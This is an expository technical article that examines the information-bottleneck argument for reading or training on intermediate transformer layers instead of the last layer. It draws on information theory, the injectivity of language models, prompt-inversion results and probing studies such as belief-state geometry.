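# Intermediate transformer layers as a training signal: the information-bottleneck argument and its evidence

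## Hidden states, readouts and the argument against the last layer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It converts text into vectors, passes them through a stack of layers and, at the top, produces a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text. Developers often also want to use the network to score the quality of an answer, flag a false statement or estimate whether a half-finished solution will succeed. The common practice is to attach a small module to the top layer. According to the information-bottleneck argument, this layer is a poor choice because training for next-token prediction removes other information from it, while layers somewhat further down still hold that information.

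### From token to next-token probabilities

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector of d numbers for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B uses a d of 4,096 and passes these vectors through 32 layers.

Each layer revises the vector at every position in two steps, described in Xiao and Zhu's *Introduction to Transformers* (2023). The attention step moves information between positions by computing, for each position, a weighted sum of vectors across positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. In models that generate text, a mask restricts this sum to the position itself and earlier ones, so only the vector at the last token can draw on the whole text. The feed-forward step then applies the same small network to each position separately.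 Layer normalisation (LN) keeps the numbers in a stable range by subtracting a vector's mean, dividing by its standard deviation and applying a learned scale and shift.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one token position after layer l, and f is everything the next layer adds to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for inspecting and altering language models, splits f into two steps. The layer first adds the attention output to h(l), then applies the feed-forward network to the result. Because of attention, f at one position also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, which the short formula doesn't show.

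The hidden state at the top is therefore the original embedding plus every layer's contribution. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, though larger additions can bury it. One reason either might happen is that the stream has limited room. Halfway up a 50-layer model, by their count, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by writing the negative of what they read.

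Only the hidden state after the top layer, h(L), goes into the prediction. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the last step as

p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h(L)))

The output matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a hidden state by W gives one number per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. In pretraining, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the training text.

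Models have different numbers of layers, so positions in the stack are easier to compare as relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Upper-intermediate layers are, by convention, those at roughly 50 to 90 percent relative depth, which in a 32-layer model means layer 16 to about layer 28.

### The standard reward head

A developer can keep the layers and exchange W for a different module, or head. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes as far as treating the head as the thing that defines the task. One such exchange produces a reward model, which assigns a response a single score as a stand-in for human preference; developers then train a chatbot to score well on it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a paper on a software library for inspecting such models, gives the standard head as

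r = w · LN(h_final) + b

where h_final is the final hidden state at the last token of the response, w is a learned vector of d numbers and b is a learned constant. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (2025) describes the same design as typical. The last token is the natural choice because of the attention mask: no earlier position has access to the complete response. Training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which people preferred one, and minimises −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As the loss falls, the gap between the two scores widens.

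The vector w is a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two responses get the same score if their normalised final hidden states differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Some reward models are more elaborate. ArmoRM, one of the two that Nadaf examines, computes 19 separate scores and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt, but it also computes those scores from the final hidden state.

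### Reading, training and intervening

The claim that intermediate layers are "better" can refer to three different operations, and a result for one does not necessarily hold for the others.

A researcher can read a signal from a model without changing the model. They run text through the frozen network, record the hidden states at some layer and feed them to a readout, a small module that turns them into a score or a prediction. A readout used to test what a layer contains is called a probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points of the same object. They blocked gradients from the probes to the network so that training the probes would not change it. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the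 information in a form simple enough for that probe to read. It does not show that the model uses the information, and Zhang and colleagues recommend follow-up causal tests before drawing that conclusion.

The logit lens is a readout that needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer, softmax(W · LN(h(l))), to show which tokens the model would predict if the stack ended there. This works to the extent that the earlier hidden state uses the same directions for the same tokens as the last one. Where the directions differ, the lens can produce nonsense even though the information is present, so Lombardo and colleagues, like several groups before them, insert a learned linear correction before W. Nadaf extends the idea to reward models by applying w to every layer.

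An intermediate loss compares something computed from layer l with a target, and its gradients adjust the weights of layer l and the layers below. The layers above get no gradient from it, so only their input changes unless a further loss at the top trains them too. LayerSkip, a method that appears in *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026), fine-tunes a language model with intermediate losses, in this case next-token losses at shallow layers.

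Intervening on a layer changes its hidden state during the forward pass without changing the model's weights. The experimenter usually adds a steering vector v, scaled by α, to the hidden state at layer l, so that h(l) ← h(l) + αv. Every later layer then computes from the altered state.

Actual methods mix these operations, which causes the confusion. Suppose a developer reads a reward from layer 20 of a model and uses it in reinforcement learning. The training loss is still applied at the last layer, because the algorithm raises or lowers the probabilities of sampled responses, which come from that layer. By contrast, a reward model with its head on layer 20 combines a readout from layer 20 with a loss at layer 20 if the layers beneath train along with the head.

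Nadaf's measurements suggest how far reading and intervening can diverge. The study used two 32-layer reward models, each with 64 components, one attention step and one feed-forward step per layer. Nadaf ranked the components by how much each added to the score along w, and then by how much the score moved when the component's output was replaced with the one it produced on the rejected response. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one comparison, the top layer's feed-forward step contributed most to the score, but swapping the output of the bottom layer's feed-forward step had by far the largest effect. The figures are rough because the test used only three pairs of responses per model, but they don't support choosing where to intervene from a reading alone.

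### What a loss at the last layer trains

The phrase "last-layer supervision" can suggest that the lower layers go untrained. They do not. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, works from the loss down through every operation that contributed to it. For a single position, the update rule gives

∂loss/∂h(l) = ∂loss/∂h(L) · (I + J(L−1)) · … · (I + J(l))

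where I is the identity matrix and J(l) is the derivative of the contribution f that takes h(l) to h(l+1). Multiplying out the brackets leaves one term without any J in it: the gradient from the top, which reaches layer l unchanged. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) analysed this direct path in image networks, and transformers use the same additive design.

Attention gives the gradient further routes to a hidden state. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) shows that the whole gradient splits into three parts relative to any given hidden state. The first comes from predicting that position's own next token. The second, called pre-caching, comes from predictions at later positions, which use the hidden state through attention. The paper takes this term from earlier work on whether language models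 prepare for tokens further ahead. The third, called circuit sharing, does not pass through the hidden state but still affects it, because every position uses the same weights and whatever the model learns for one position changes its computation at all the others.

An intermediate hidden state affects the next-token prediction at its own position and, through attention in the layers above it, predictions at later positions. The final hidden state affects only its own next-token prediction, because there is no attention above it. Pretraining therefore sends no gradient through it for information that only a later position could use, though shared weights may put such information there anyway as a side effect.

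The gradient is also compressed before it reaches any layer. It starts with one component per vocabulary token, and W projects it down to d dimensions. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured this compression in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's norm, its overall length, is lost at this step. In a controlled test, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with identical layers and varied only the rank of the output matrix, from 32 to 4,096. The model with the highest rank reached the final loss of the lowest-rank model about 16 times faster. This compression is a weakness of supervision through the output matrix, but it does not favour one depth over another. The last layer receives the same compressed gradient that it passes down, and an intermediate loss that predicts tokens from a d-dimensional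 hidden state has the same restriction.

### The argument in four premises

The information bottleneck is the principle that a good representation keeps what helps to predict a target and discards the rest of the input. If the target is the next token, a last layer that follows the principle closely will be a bad source for much else. Set out in full, the argument against the last layer has four premises:

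1. Training shapes the last layer for next-token prediction.
2. The last layer therefore drops or obscures other information.
3. Upper-intermediate layers still hold that information in usable form.
4. Signals read from those layers, or applied to them, therefore train or steer models better.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) illustrates the reasoning behind premise 1 with the sum 347 + 231. A model that writes the answer, 578, digit by digit has to produce the 5 first. The loss at that position rewards the 5 but neither rewards nor penalizes having the 7 and the 8 ready. The paper presents this as a claim about what training rewards, which leaves open what a model can represent. The claim applies most strictly to the final hidden state, because an intermediate state at the same position can receive gradient from the later losses on the 7 and the 8.

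*NITP* (2026), which proposes an additional training signal for pretraining, combines premises 1 and 2. According to the paper, deeper layers progressively discard detail and keep only the sparse features that next-token prediction requires. But it places the semantically richest layers early in the stack, well below the upper-intermediate range, so agreeing that the last layer loses detail does not determine which layer to use instead.

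Each premise can fail separately. Premise 1 describes pretraining, but fine-tuning an entire reward model trains its last layer on a new objective, and how much pretraining still shapes that layer is an empirical question. Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 if good prediction requires the information at issue, or if the residual stream has room to carry it unused. Dropping information also differs from obscuring it, because a stronger readout can recover obscured information. This is the difference between mutual information and usable information. Premise 3 fails if the information is in a lower layer, if the best depth varies by task, or if a linear head cannot extract the information.

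Premise 4 combines claims about reading, training and intervening, and is the premise of most practical interest. A probe might decode correctness best at 70 percent depth and still supply a reward that a model in training learns to exploit. An intermediate loss might improve layer 20 but worsen the layers that build on it. Conversely, a loss at layer 20 could help simply because its gradient takes a shorter route to the lower layers, even if the last layer is missing nothing. A method's success with intermediate layers is therefore weak evidence for premises 2 and 3, unless the experiment also compares the same readout at different depths.

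## Does the last layer lose information?

Premise 2 is that the last layer drops or obscures information that next-token prediction does not require. Mutual information is the standard measure of dropped information, and by that measure the last layer of a standard transformer drops none if the arithmetic is exact. The premise is better supported for obscured information, which requires a different measure.

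### Mutual information and the bottleneck objective

The entropy H(Y) of a variable Y is the uncertainty about its value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 4,096 equally likely patterns has 12 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero if the two variables are independent, and it cannot exceed H(Y). *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021) also lists the property that invertible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, which is very important here. A layer could scramble its hidden states beyond recognition without changing the mutual information, as long as some procedure could undo the scrambling.

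Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used this quantity to define a good summary of an input. One of their examples is speech, where a transcript has far less entropy than the sound recording but keeps the words. Given an input X and a target Y, they look for the representation T that minimises

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

The first term penalises every bit of information that T retains about the input, the second rewards every bit it retains about the target, and β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0, the best representation maps all inputs to a single point. As β grows, the representation becomes arbitrarily detailed.

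Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed this trade-off as a goal for every layer of a neural network. They saw no reason to think existing training methods reach the optimum, but they expected successive layers to move towards it. If the target is the next token, their expectation implies that the last layer keeps the least information that doesn't help predict that token, which is the case against using that layer.

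Ordinary pretraining, however, minimises only part of the information-bottleneck objective. Averaged over text, the next-token loss equals H(Y|T) plus a penalty for imperfect predictions, so lowering it tends to raise I(T;Y). The loss does not penalise I(X;T), so if a language model compresses its input, something else must cause the compression, such as the limited width of the layers or the dynamics of training.

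### Why depth cannot add information

Write Z(l) for the hidden states of all positions after layer l, taken together, and let Y be any property of the text, for example whether an answer is correct. Each layer is deterministic, so Z(l) completely fixes Z(l+1). The chain rule of information theory splits what the two layers jointly reveal about Y in two ways:

I(Y; Z(l), Z(l+1)) = I(Y; Z(l)) + I(Y; Z(l+1) | Z(l))

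I(Y; Z(l), Z(l+1)) = I(Y; Z(l+1)) + I(Y; Z(l) | Z(l+1))

The last term of the first line is zero, because someone who already knows Z(l) learns nothing new from Z(l+1). The last term of the second line cannot be negative. It follows that

I(Y; Z(l)) ≥ I(Y; Z(l+1))

By the data processing inequality, higher layers cannot recover information about the target that a lower layer has lost, as Tishby and Zaslavsky point out. If X is the text, Y is the target and Z(l) is the output of layer l, then I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;Z(1)) ≥ … ≥ I(Y;Z(L)). The residual stream doesn't change this, because h + f(h) is still a function of the layer's input h.

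The inequality supports the argument against the last layer less than it seems to, because it doesn't favour the upper-intermediate layers. It guarantees that layer 32 holds no more information than layer 20, but also that layer 20 holds no more than layer 1 and that a set of layers holds no more than its shallowest member.

It also permits equality, which holds for every target if Z(l) can be reconstructed from Z(l+1). *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018) expressed the usual expectation that layers are probably not invertible, so information probably decreases strictly from each layer to the next. Premise 2 depends mainly on whether this is true of transformers.

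### One position and all positions

The inequality applies to the hidden states of all positions taken together, while a standard reward head reads only the last position. A single position can gain information with depth because attention brings it in from other positions.

Take a text of two tokens, each a random bit, and let the target be the first bit. Before the first layer, the vector at the second position encodes only the second token, so it holds 0 bits about the target. If an attention step then copies the first token's vector into the second position, that position holds 1 bit. The two positions together held 1 bit all along. For a single position t, the inequality that does hold compares its new hidden state with everything it could draw on:

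I(Y; h_1(l), …, h_t(l)) ≥ I(Y; h_t(l+1))

The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether a probe on the last token will predict correctness better at layer 20 or at layer 32. Averaging hidden states over positions doesn't change this, because an average can hold less information than the full set.

### The injectivity theorem

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability one over the random initial weights, two different prompts lead to different final hidden states at the last token, which is the vector a standard reward head takes as input. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.

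The proof applies to text-generating transformers with a causal mask, at least one attention head per layer, a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. The model's components must be real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes them around every point. Softmax, the common activation function GELU and layer normalisation with a small positive constant in its denominator all meet this condition. Functions with a kink, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), do not. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. Training must consist of finitely many steps of gradient descent, on the whole dataset or on batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The theorem as stated does not quite match practice, because developers usually train language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight.

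The argument runs as follows. Fix two prompts s and s′ and define

g(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

where θ stands for all the weights and r for the final hidden state at the last token. The function g is real-analytic, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can simply pass that token's embedding to the top. If they differ earlier, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. Random weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one, and because there are finitely many prompts, this holds for all pairs at once.

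The result still holds after training. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but except on a negligible set of weights, it cannot flatten a region with volume into one without volume. After any finite number of steps, the weights therefore still have a continuous distribution, and the probability that they produce a collision is still zero.

If the final hidden state r at the last token identifies the prompt X, it determines everything that the prompt determines, so I(Y; r) = I(Y; X) for every target Y. Every inequality in the chain from the text to the top layer becomes an equality. Under the theorem's conditions, premise 2 is therefore false if "information" means mutual information.

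This conflicts less than it appears to with the older view that layers destroy information. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not injective on arbitrary input vectors, but treats them as invertible on actual language, where the inputs are sequences of tokens. Layer normalisation, for instance, maps a vector and its double to almost the same output, but this loses information about the prompt only if two prompts produce such a pair.

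Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, code and a mixed corpus, and compared the last-token hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion in total. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none in any model at any layer. For a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose hidden states lay closest to another prompt's, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and compared the results. They found no collisions among these pairs either, more than 343 billion per model. Someone could still build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

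In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between the hidden states of two prompts was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the layers and 0.620 after the last. The distances grew, whereas we would expect them to shrink if the last layer were merging prompts. The comparison is rough because these distances are absolute, and hidden states tend to grow in length as layers add to them.

### Getting the text back out

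A hidden state can be unique to one prompt even if no one knows how to recover the prompt from it. Nikolaou and colleagues present an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs the prompt from the hidden states at one layer, working from left to right. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces it. Once that token is known, the hidden state at the second position depends only on the second token, so the algorithm repeats the search there and at each later position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials.

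The algorithm uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order took about 3,900 seconds. With Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both with weights rounded to 4 bits, the algorithm also recovered every prompt and tried less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary on average.

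This result is weaker than the theorem. SIPIT uses the hidden states of all positions, so it only has to recover one token from each, given the tokens before it. A reward head on the last token has one vector for the whole text. Nikolaou and colleagues say that exact recovery from that vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

Even with all positions available, how much of the input can be recovered depends on how thorough the search is. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, inverted the last layer of GPT-2 by adjusting an artificial embedding at each position until it reproduced the hidden state, then finding the nearest real token. With 250 adjustment steps per token, they recovered about 14 percent of ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps they recovered 84 percent, and with a longer list of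 candidate tokens as well, 97.5 percent. These gains came from the search alone, since the last layer had the same information in every run. The remaining errors were mostly near misses among common function words, whose embeddings lie close together.

The text's trail does not end at the last layer either. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that a model's output probabilities reveal its final hidden state up to a linear map. Let z be the final hidden state after normalisation, LN(h(L)), and let w_i be the row of the output matrix for token i. Softmax divides all its outputs by the same sum, and subtracting one log-probability from another cancels that sum:

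log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · z

With j fixed, d of these differences together form the vector Az, where A is a d × d matrix. If A is invertible, the differences determine z exactly. Some sets of tokens give A nearly dependent rows, which makes it close to non-invertible, so in practice the researchers used a random set of d + 100 tokens.

Choosing one token is a narrow task, but the model outputs a probability for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 128,000, and together those probabilities contain all the information in z. This weakens an intuition behind premise 2, that predicting the next token requires only a few features.

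Nazir and colleagues then trained a second language model to reconstruct prompts from these outputs. When given Llama 2 Chat's output at a single step, which amounts to one final hidden state, the second model recovered 24.3 percent of held-out prompts exactly. A version given outputs from up to 64 steps recovered 51.1 percent. Llama 2 Chat always picked its most probable token in this experiment, so the prompt fully determined the later outputs. If the final hidden state at the first step already identifies the prompt, the later ones add no mutual information, yet including them more than doubled the share of prompts recovered.

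### Rounding, noise and a dispute over measurement

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. The final hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B at one position has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2^65,536 different values. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries up to 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible strings than hidden states, and some strings must share one. On real hardware, then, the map from prompts to one position's hidden state cannot be injective if prompts can be arbitrarily long. This does not show that real documents collide, because almost all possible strings are gibberish and real text has far less entropy per token. The limit does not apply to the hidden states of all positions together, because their number grows with the text.

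Rounding can also erase small contributions to the residual stream. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values around 100 are 0.5 apart, so a layer that adds 0.01 to a coordinate of 100 leaves it unchanged. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights, but they rounded the weights and not the hidden states.

SIPIT still works if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Noise matters much more for measuring information layer by layer, and it was central to a long dispute.

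In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on 4,096 input patterns. The networks' neurons used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. To calculate mutual information, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins. The information these outputs carried about the input rose briefly and then fell for most of training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of the training steps and believed that it largely explains why deep networks do not overfit.

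In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result, but the compression disappeared from the hidden layers when they replaced tanh with ReLU. They attributed the compression to growing weights, which push tanh outputs towards −1 and 1, where many different values fall into the two outermost bins. When they spaced the bins to distinguish values near those extremes, most layers of the same tanh network no longer compressed. At full machine precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits, the entropy of the 4,096 input patterns. Information fell only in the highest, smallest layers near the end of training, when the outputs reached the limits of that precision. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen later confirmed that the choice of bins can produce results for or against the theory.

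Better estimation does not solve the problem. In a deterministic network with finitely many inputs, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the input unless two inputs produce exactly the same activations. With continuous inputs, it is generally infinite. Because neither value can fall gradually, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the quantity as vacuous in such networks. The remedies it lists include adding noise to the activations or weights and replacing mutual information with another measure. Adding noise makes the quantity finite, but it remains notoriously hard to estimate from high-dimensional data.

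Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had recognized part of this problem. They noted that mutual information ignores how complex a function is, and they recommended adding a little noise to address this. Saxe and colleagues object that the networks contain no such noise, so the amount added is arbitrary. In their example of a two-layer linear network, dividing the first layer's weights by a constant and multiplying the second layer's by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the information measured between the layers.

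The data processing inequality also does not hold for measured information when noise is added only for the measurement, because the noise added to layer 10 never reaches layer 20. Measured information can then rise with depth, and any reported peak depends on the bins or noise used to measure it.

The dispute produced some useful evidence for premise 2. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) added noise to the network itself, which gives mutual information a definite value, and observed compression in some cases. It also shows that in deterministic networks, binned estimates of mutual information track clustering, meaning how close together the hidden states of different inputs are. Saxe and colleagues, using measurement noise, found that hidden layers lost information about task-irrelevant input features even while their total information about the input grew. A network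 can therefore move the hidden states of inputs that differ only in irrelevant features close together without making them identical. For a readout with limited precision, that may be almost as bad as losing the distinction between them.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the readout part of the definition. They choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear readouts, and ask how well its best member can do:

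H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the value y given x, E is the average over the data, and ∅ means that the predictor gets no input. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that the family may approach but not reach.) Usable information is how much the family's lowest average loss falls when its predictors are given X. It is never negative, because the family must include predictors that ignore X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

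It is also much easier to estimate, by training a probe and measuring its loss on held-out data. For linear readouts with capped weights, Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any topic label as its plain text, since unlimited computation can turn one into the other. For a family of ordinary text classifiers, however, the encrypted message has almost no usable information about the topic, and decrypting it creates that information.

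Alain and Bengio illustrate the same effect with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes. Only the photograph would help a person in danger. In ResNet-50, an image network, their linear probes misclassified 94 percent of images after the first block and 31 percent after the sixteenth. The data processing inequality rules out any gain in mutual information from block to block, so the improvement came entirely from a format that linear probes can use more easily.

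Those probes predicted the classes on which the network had trained. Usable information about something other than those classes can fall. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) built a task to test this in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*. Their network receives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of two targets, one on the left and one on the right. It must output the side of the target that matches the board's dominant colour. The answer depends on both the dominant colour and the arrangement of the targets, so the network needs the dominant colour to find the answer but can discard that colour afterwards.

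The researchers trained separate small networks to decode each layer. The last layer held about 1 bit of usable information about the side and about 0 bits about the colour, while earlier layers held more about the colour. Results were similar with 10 and 20 colours. This is an example of premise 2, and it holds even though the decoders were not restricted to linear readouts.

Two details limit how far these results apply to language models. First, the smallest network used ReLU and had only three units in its last layer, so the injectivity theorem does not apply and that layer may have lost the colour information entirely. A transformer's final hidden state has thousands of dimensions and still includes what earlier layers wrote, unless something cancelled it. Second, training history affected the results. Networks that first learned to report the colour kept some of that structure after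 being retrained to report only the side.

### A worked example: the XOR of two bits

A small constructed example shows how usable information can rise and then fall while mutual information stays constant. Let a and b be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let the target y be +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits. Three successive layers hold the following:

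| Layer | Contents | Mutual information with y | Linearly usable without noise | Linearly usable with noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | a, b, y | 1 bit | 1 bit | almost 1 bit |
| 3 | a, b, 0.01y | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |

In layer 1, a and b determine y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear readout computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and turns it into a probability that y is +1. The two inputs with differing signs, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), have an average score of c, and so do the two with matching signs. Because the log loss is convex, spreading scores around their average can only increase the mean loss. The best linear readout therefore gives a and b zero weight and always outputs 50 percent, which leaves the full bit of uncertainty about y.

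Layer 2 computes −ab and stores it as a third coordinate. This requires a nonlinear operation, which a transformer's feed-forward network can perform. A linear readout now puts all its weight on that coordinate, and its loss approaches zero as the weight grows. The layer makes y linearly decodable without adding any information about it.

Layer 3 multiplies the third coordinate by 0.01. Without noise, nothing is lost, since the readout can make its weight 100 times larger. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate before the readout. The signal in the third coordinate is a tenth as large as the noise, and for such weak signals the information is approximately

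½ · (0.01 / 0.1)² / ln 2 ≈ 0.007 bits

The best linear readout of layer 3 predicts y correctly about 54 percent of the time. In layer 2 the same noise is harmless, because the signal is ten times as large as the noise. A nonlinear readout would be almost perfect even in layer 3, because a and b are still there at full size and it could compute their XOR.

In a real network, the noise stands for rounding and for unrelated features of the text that vary along the same direction. Limited data also makes small signals hard to detect. With noise of 0.1, it takes about 400 labelled examples to distinguish a signal of 0.01 from zero at two standard errors. Penalties on large weights also limit how much information a readout can extract. If the readout's weight cannot exceed 1, it extracts 0.55 bits from layer 2 and 0.007 bits from layer 3, even without noise.

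### The version of premise 2 that survives

The defensible version of premise 2 specifies a target and a class of readouts. A linear readout with limited data and precision may extract less about that target from the last layer than from a lower one. This is an empirical claim, and it can hold for one target but not another in the same model.

In theory, training favours a last layer in which anything that changes the next-token probabilities is linearly readable, because the output matrix W is itself a linear readout. If the correctness of an answer affects which words come next, the last layer may well be the best place to read it. Training does not favour keeping a feature readable in this way if it matters little for the next token, and larger contributions can obscure it, as in layer 3 of the example.

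Moving the readout to a lower layer is only one way to recover a feature that is hard to read from the last layer. Someone fine-tuning the whole model can train layer 3 to stop shrinking the coordinate, and someone with a frozen model can use a nonlinear readout or more labelled data. So if a linear probe does better at layer 20 than at layer 32, layer 32 may still contain the information. Fitting a stronger readout to layer 32 is a simple way to check. If it closes the gap, the information was there but was harder for a linear probe to use.

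## Next-token training and the quality of last-layer features

Good evidence supports premise 1, that training shapes the last layer for next-token prediction. Evidence is mixed for the general version of premise 3, that somewhat earlier layers hold other information in more usable form. The result depends on the task, how the readout combines token positions, and whether developers have trained the last layer for something else.

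Lombardo and colleagues show which layers shape the features for next-token prediction. They fitted their learned linear correction to every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In two 32-billion-parameter models, the corrected lens already identified the model's eventual top token at about 20 percent of positions after the first layer. The plain logit lens identified almost none until the final phase, when large updates along a few directions put the top token into a form that the output matrix can decode. On average, this phase covers the last 21 percent of the layers, so it overlaps with the top of the upper-intermediate range.

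### Belief states in small transformers

A last layer tuned to predict the next token may still hold all the other information a model should represent at each position. Testing this requires knowing what that information is, and nobody knows this for ordinary text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, therefore trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which they could calculate it.

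The sequences came from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state but can assign a probability to each one. This list of probabilities is the belief state η, and each new token x updates it by Bayes' rule:

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. The belief state contains everything in the past tokens that helps predict all future tokens, which can be more than is needed to predict the next one.

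The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state implies different next-token probabilities, so a model that predicts well must keep the beliefs apart all the way to the top. Plotted inside a triangle, the beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues took the final hidden state a, a vector of 64 numbers, for every possible input and fitted a linear regression to the true belief b:

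b ≈ Ma + c

The regression uses the matrix M and the vector c that minimise the mean squared error. Its predicted beliefs reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the data worked almost as well on the other 80 percent. After the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

The second process, random-random-XOR (RRXOR), repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has five hidden states: one before the first bit, two after it (for a 0 or a 1), and two before the third bit, depending on what the XOR will be. For an observer who knows the state, the next bit is a coin flip in each of the first three states, so telling them apart doesn't reduce the next-token loss at that position. The difference matters one token later, because a second bit of 1 is followed by a 1 if the first bit was 0 and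 by a 0 if it was 1. An observer who is still working out the position in the cycle can hold other beliefs about the state, which brings the total to 36 possible beliefs.

Here the regression failed on the final hidden state and on each lower layer alone. The beliefs became readable only when Shai and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers into one vector. Distances between the recovered beliefs then matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities.

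The transformer's structure suggests why. A distinction that matters only for later tokens must be present somewhere in the stack, but it need not be in the last layer, which has no attention above it. Training also does not require all of this information to be in one layer. One layer might encode the position in the cycle and another the value of the first bit, and a regression on all layers can combine the two.

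RRXOR is the clearest support for premises 1 and 2, but it counts against the usual remedy of moving the readout from the last layer to a lower one, because no single layer represented the beliefs linearly. Concatenating the layers worked, though it gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier.

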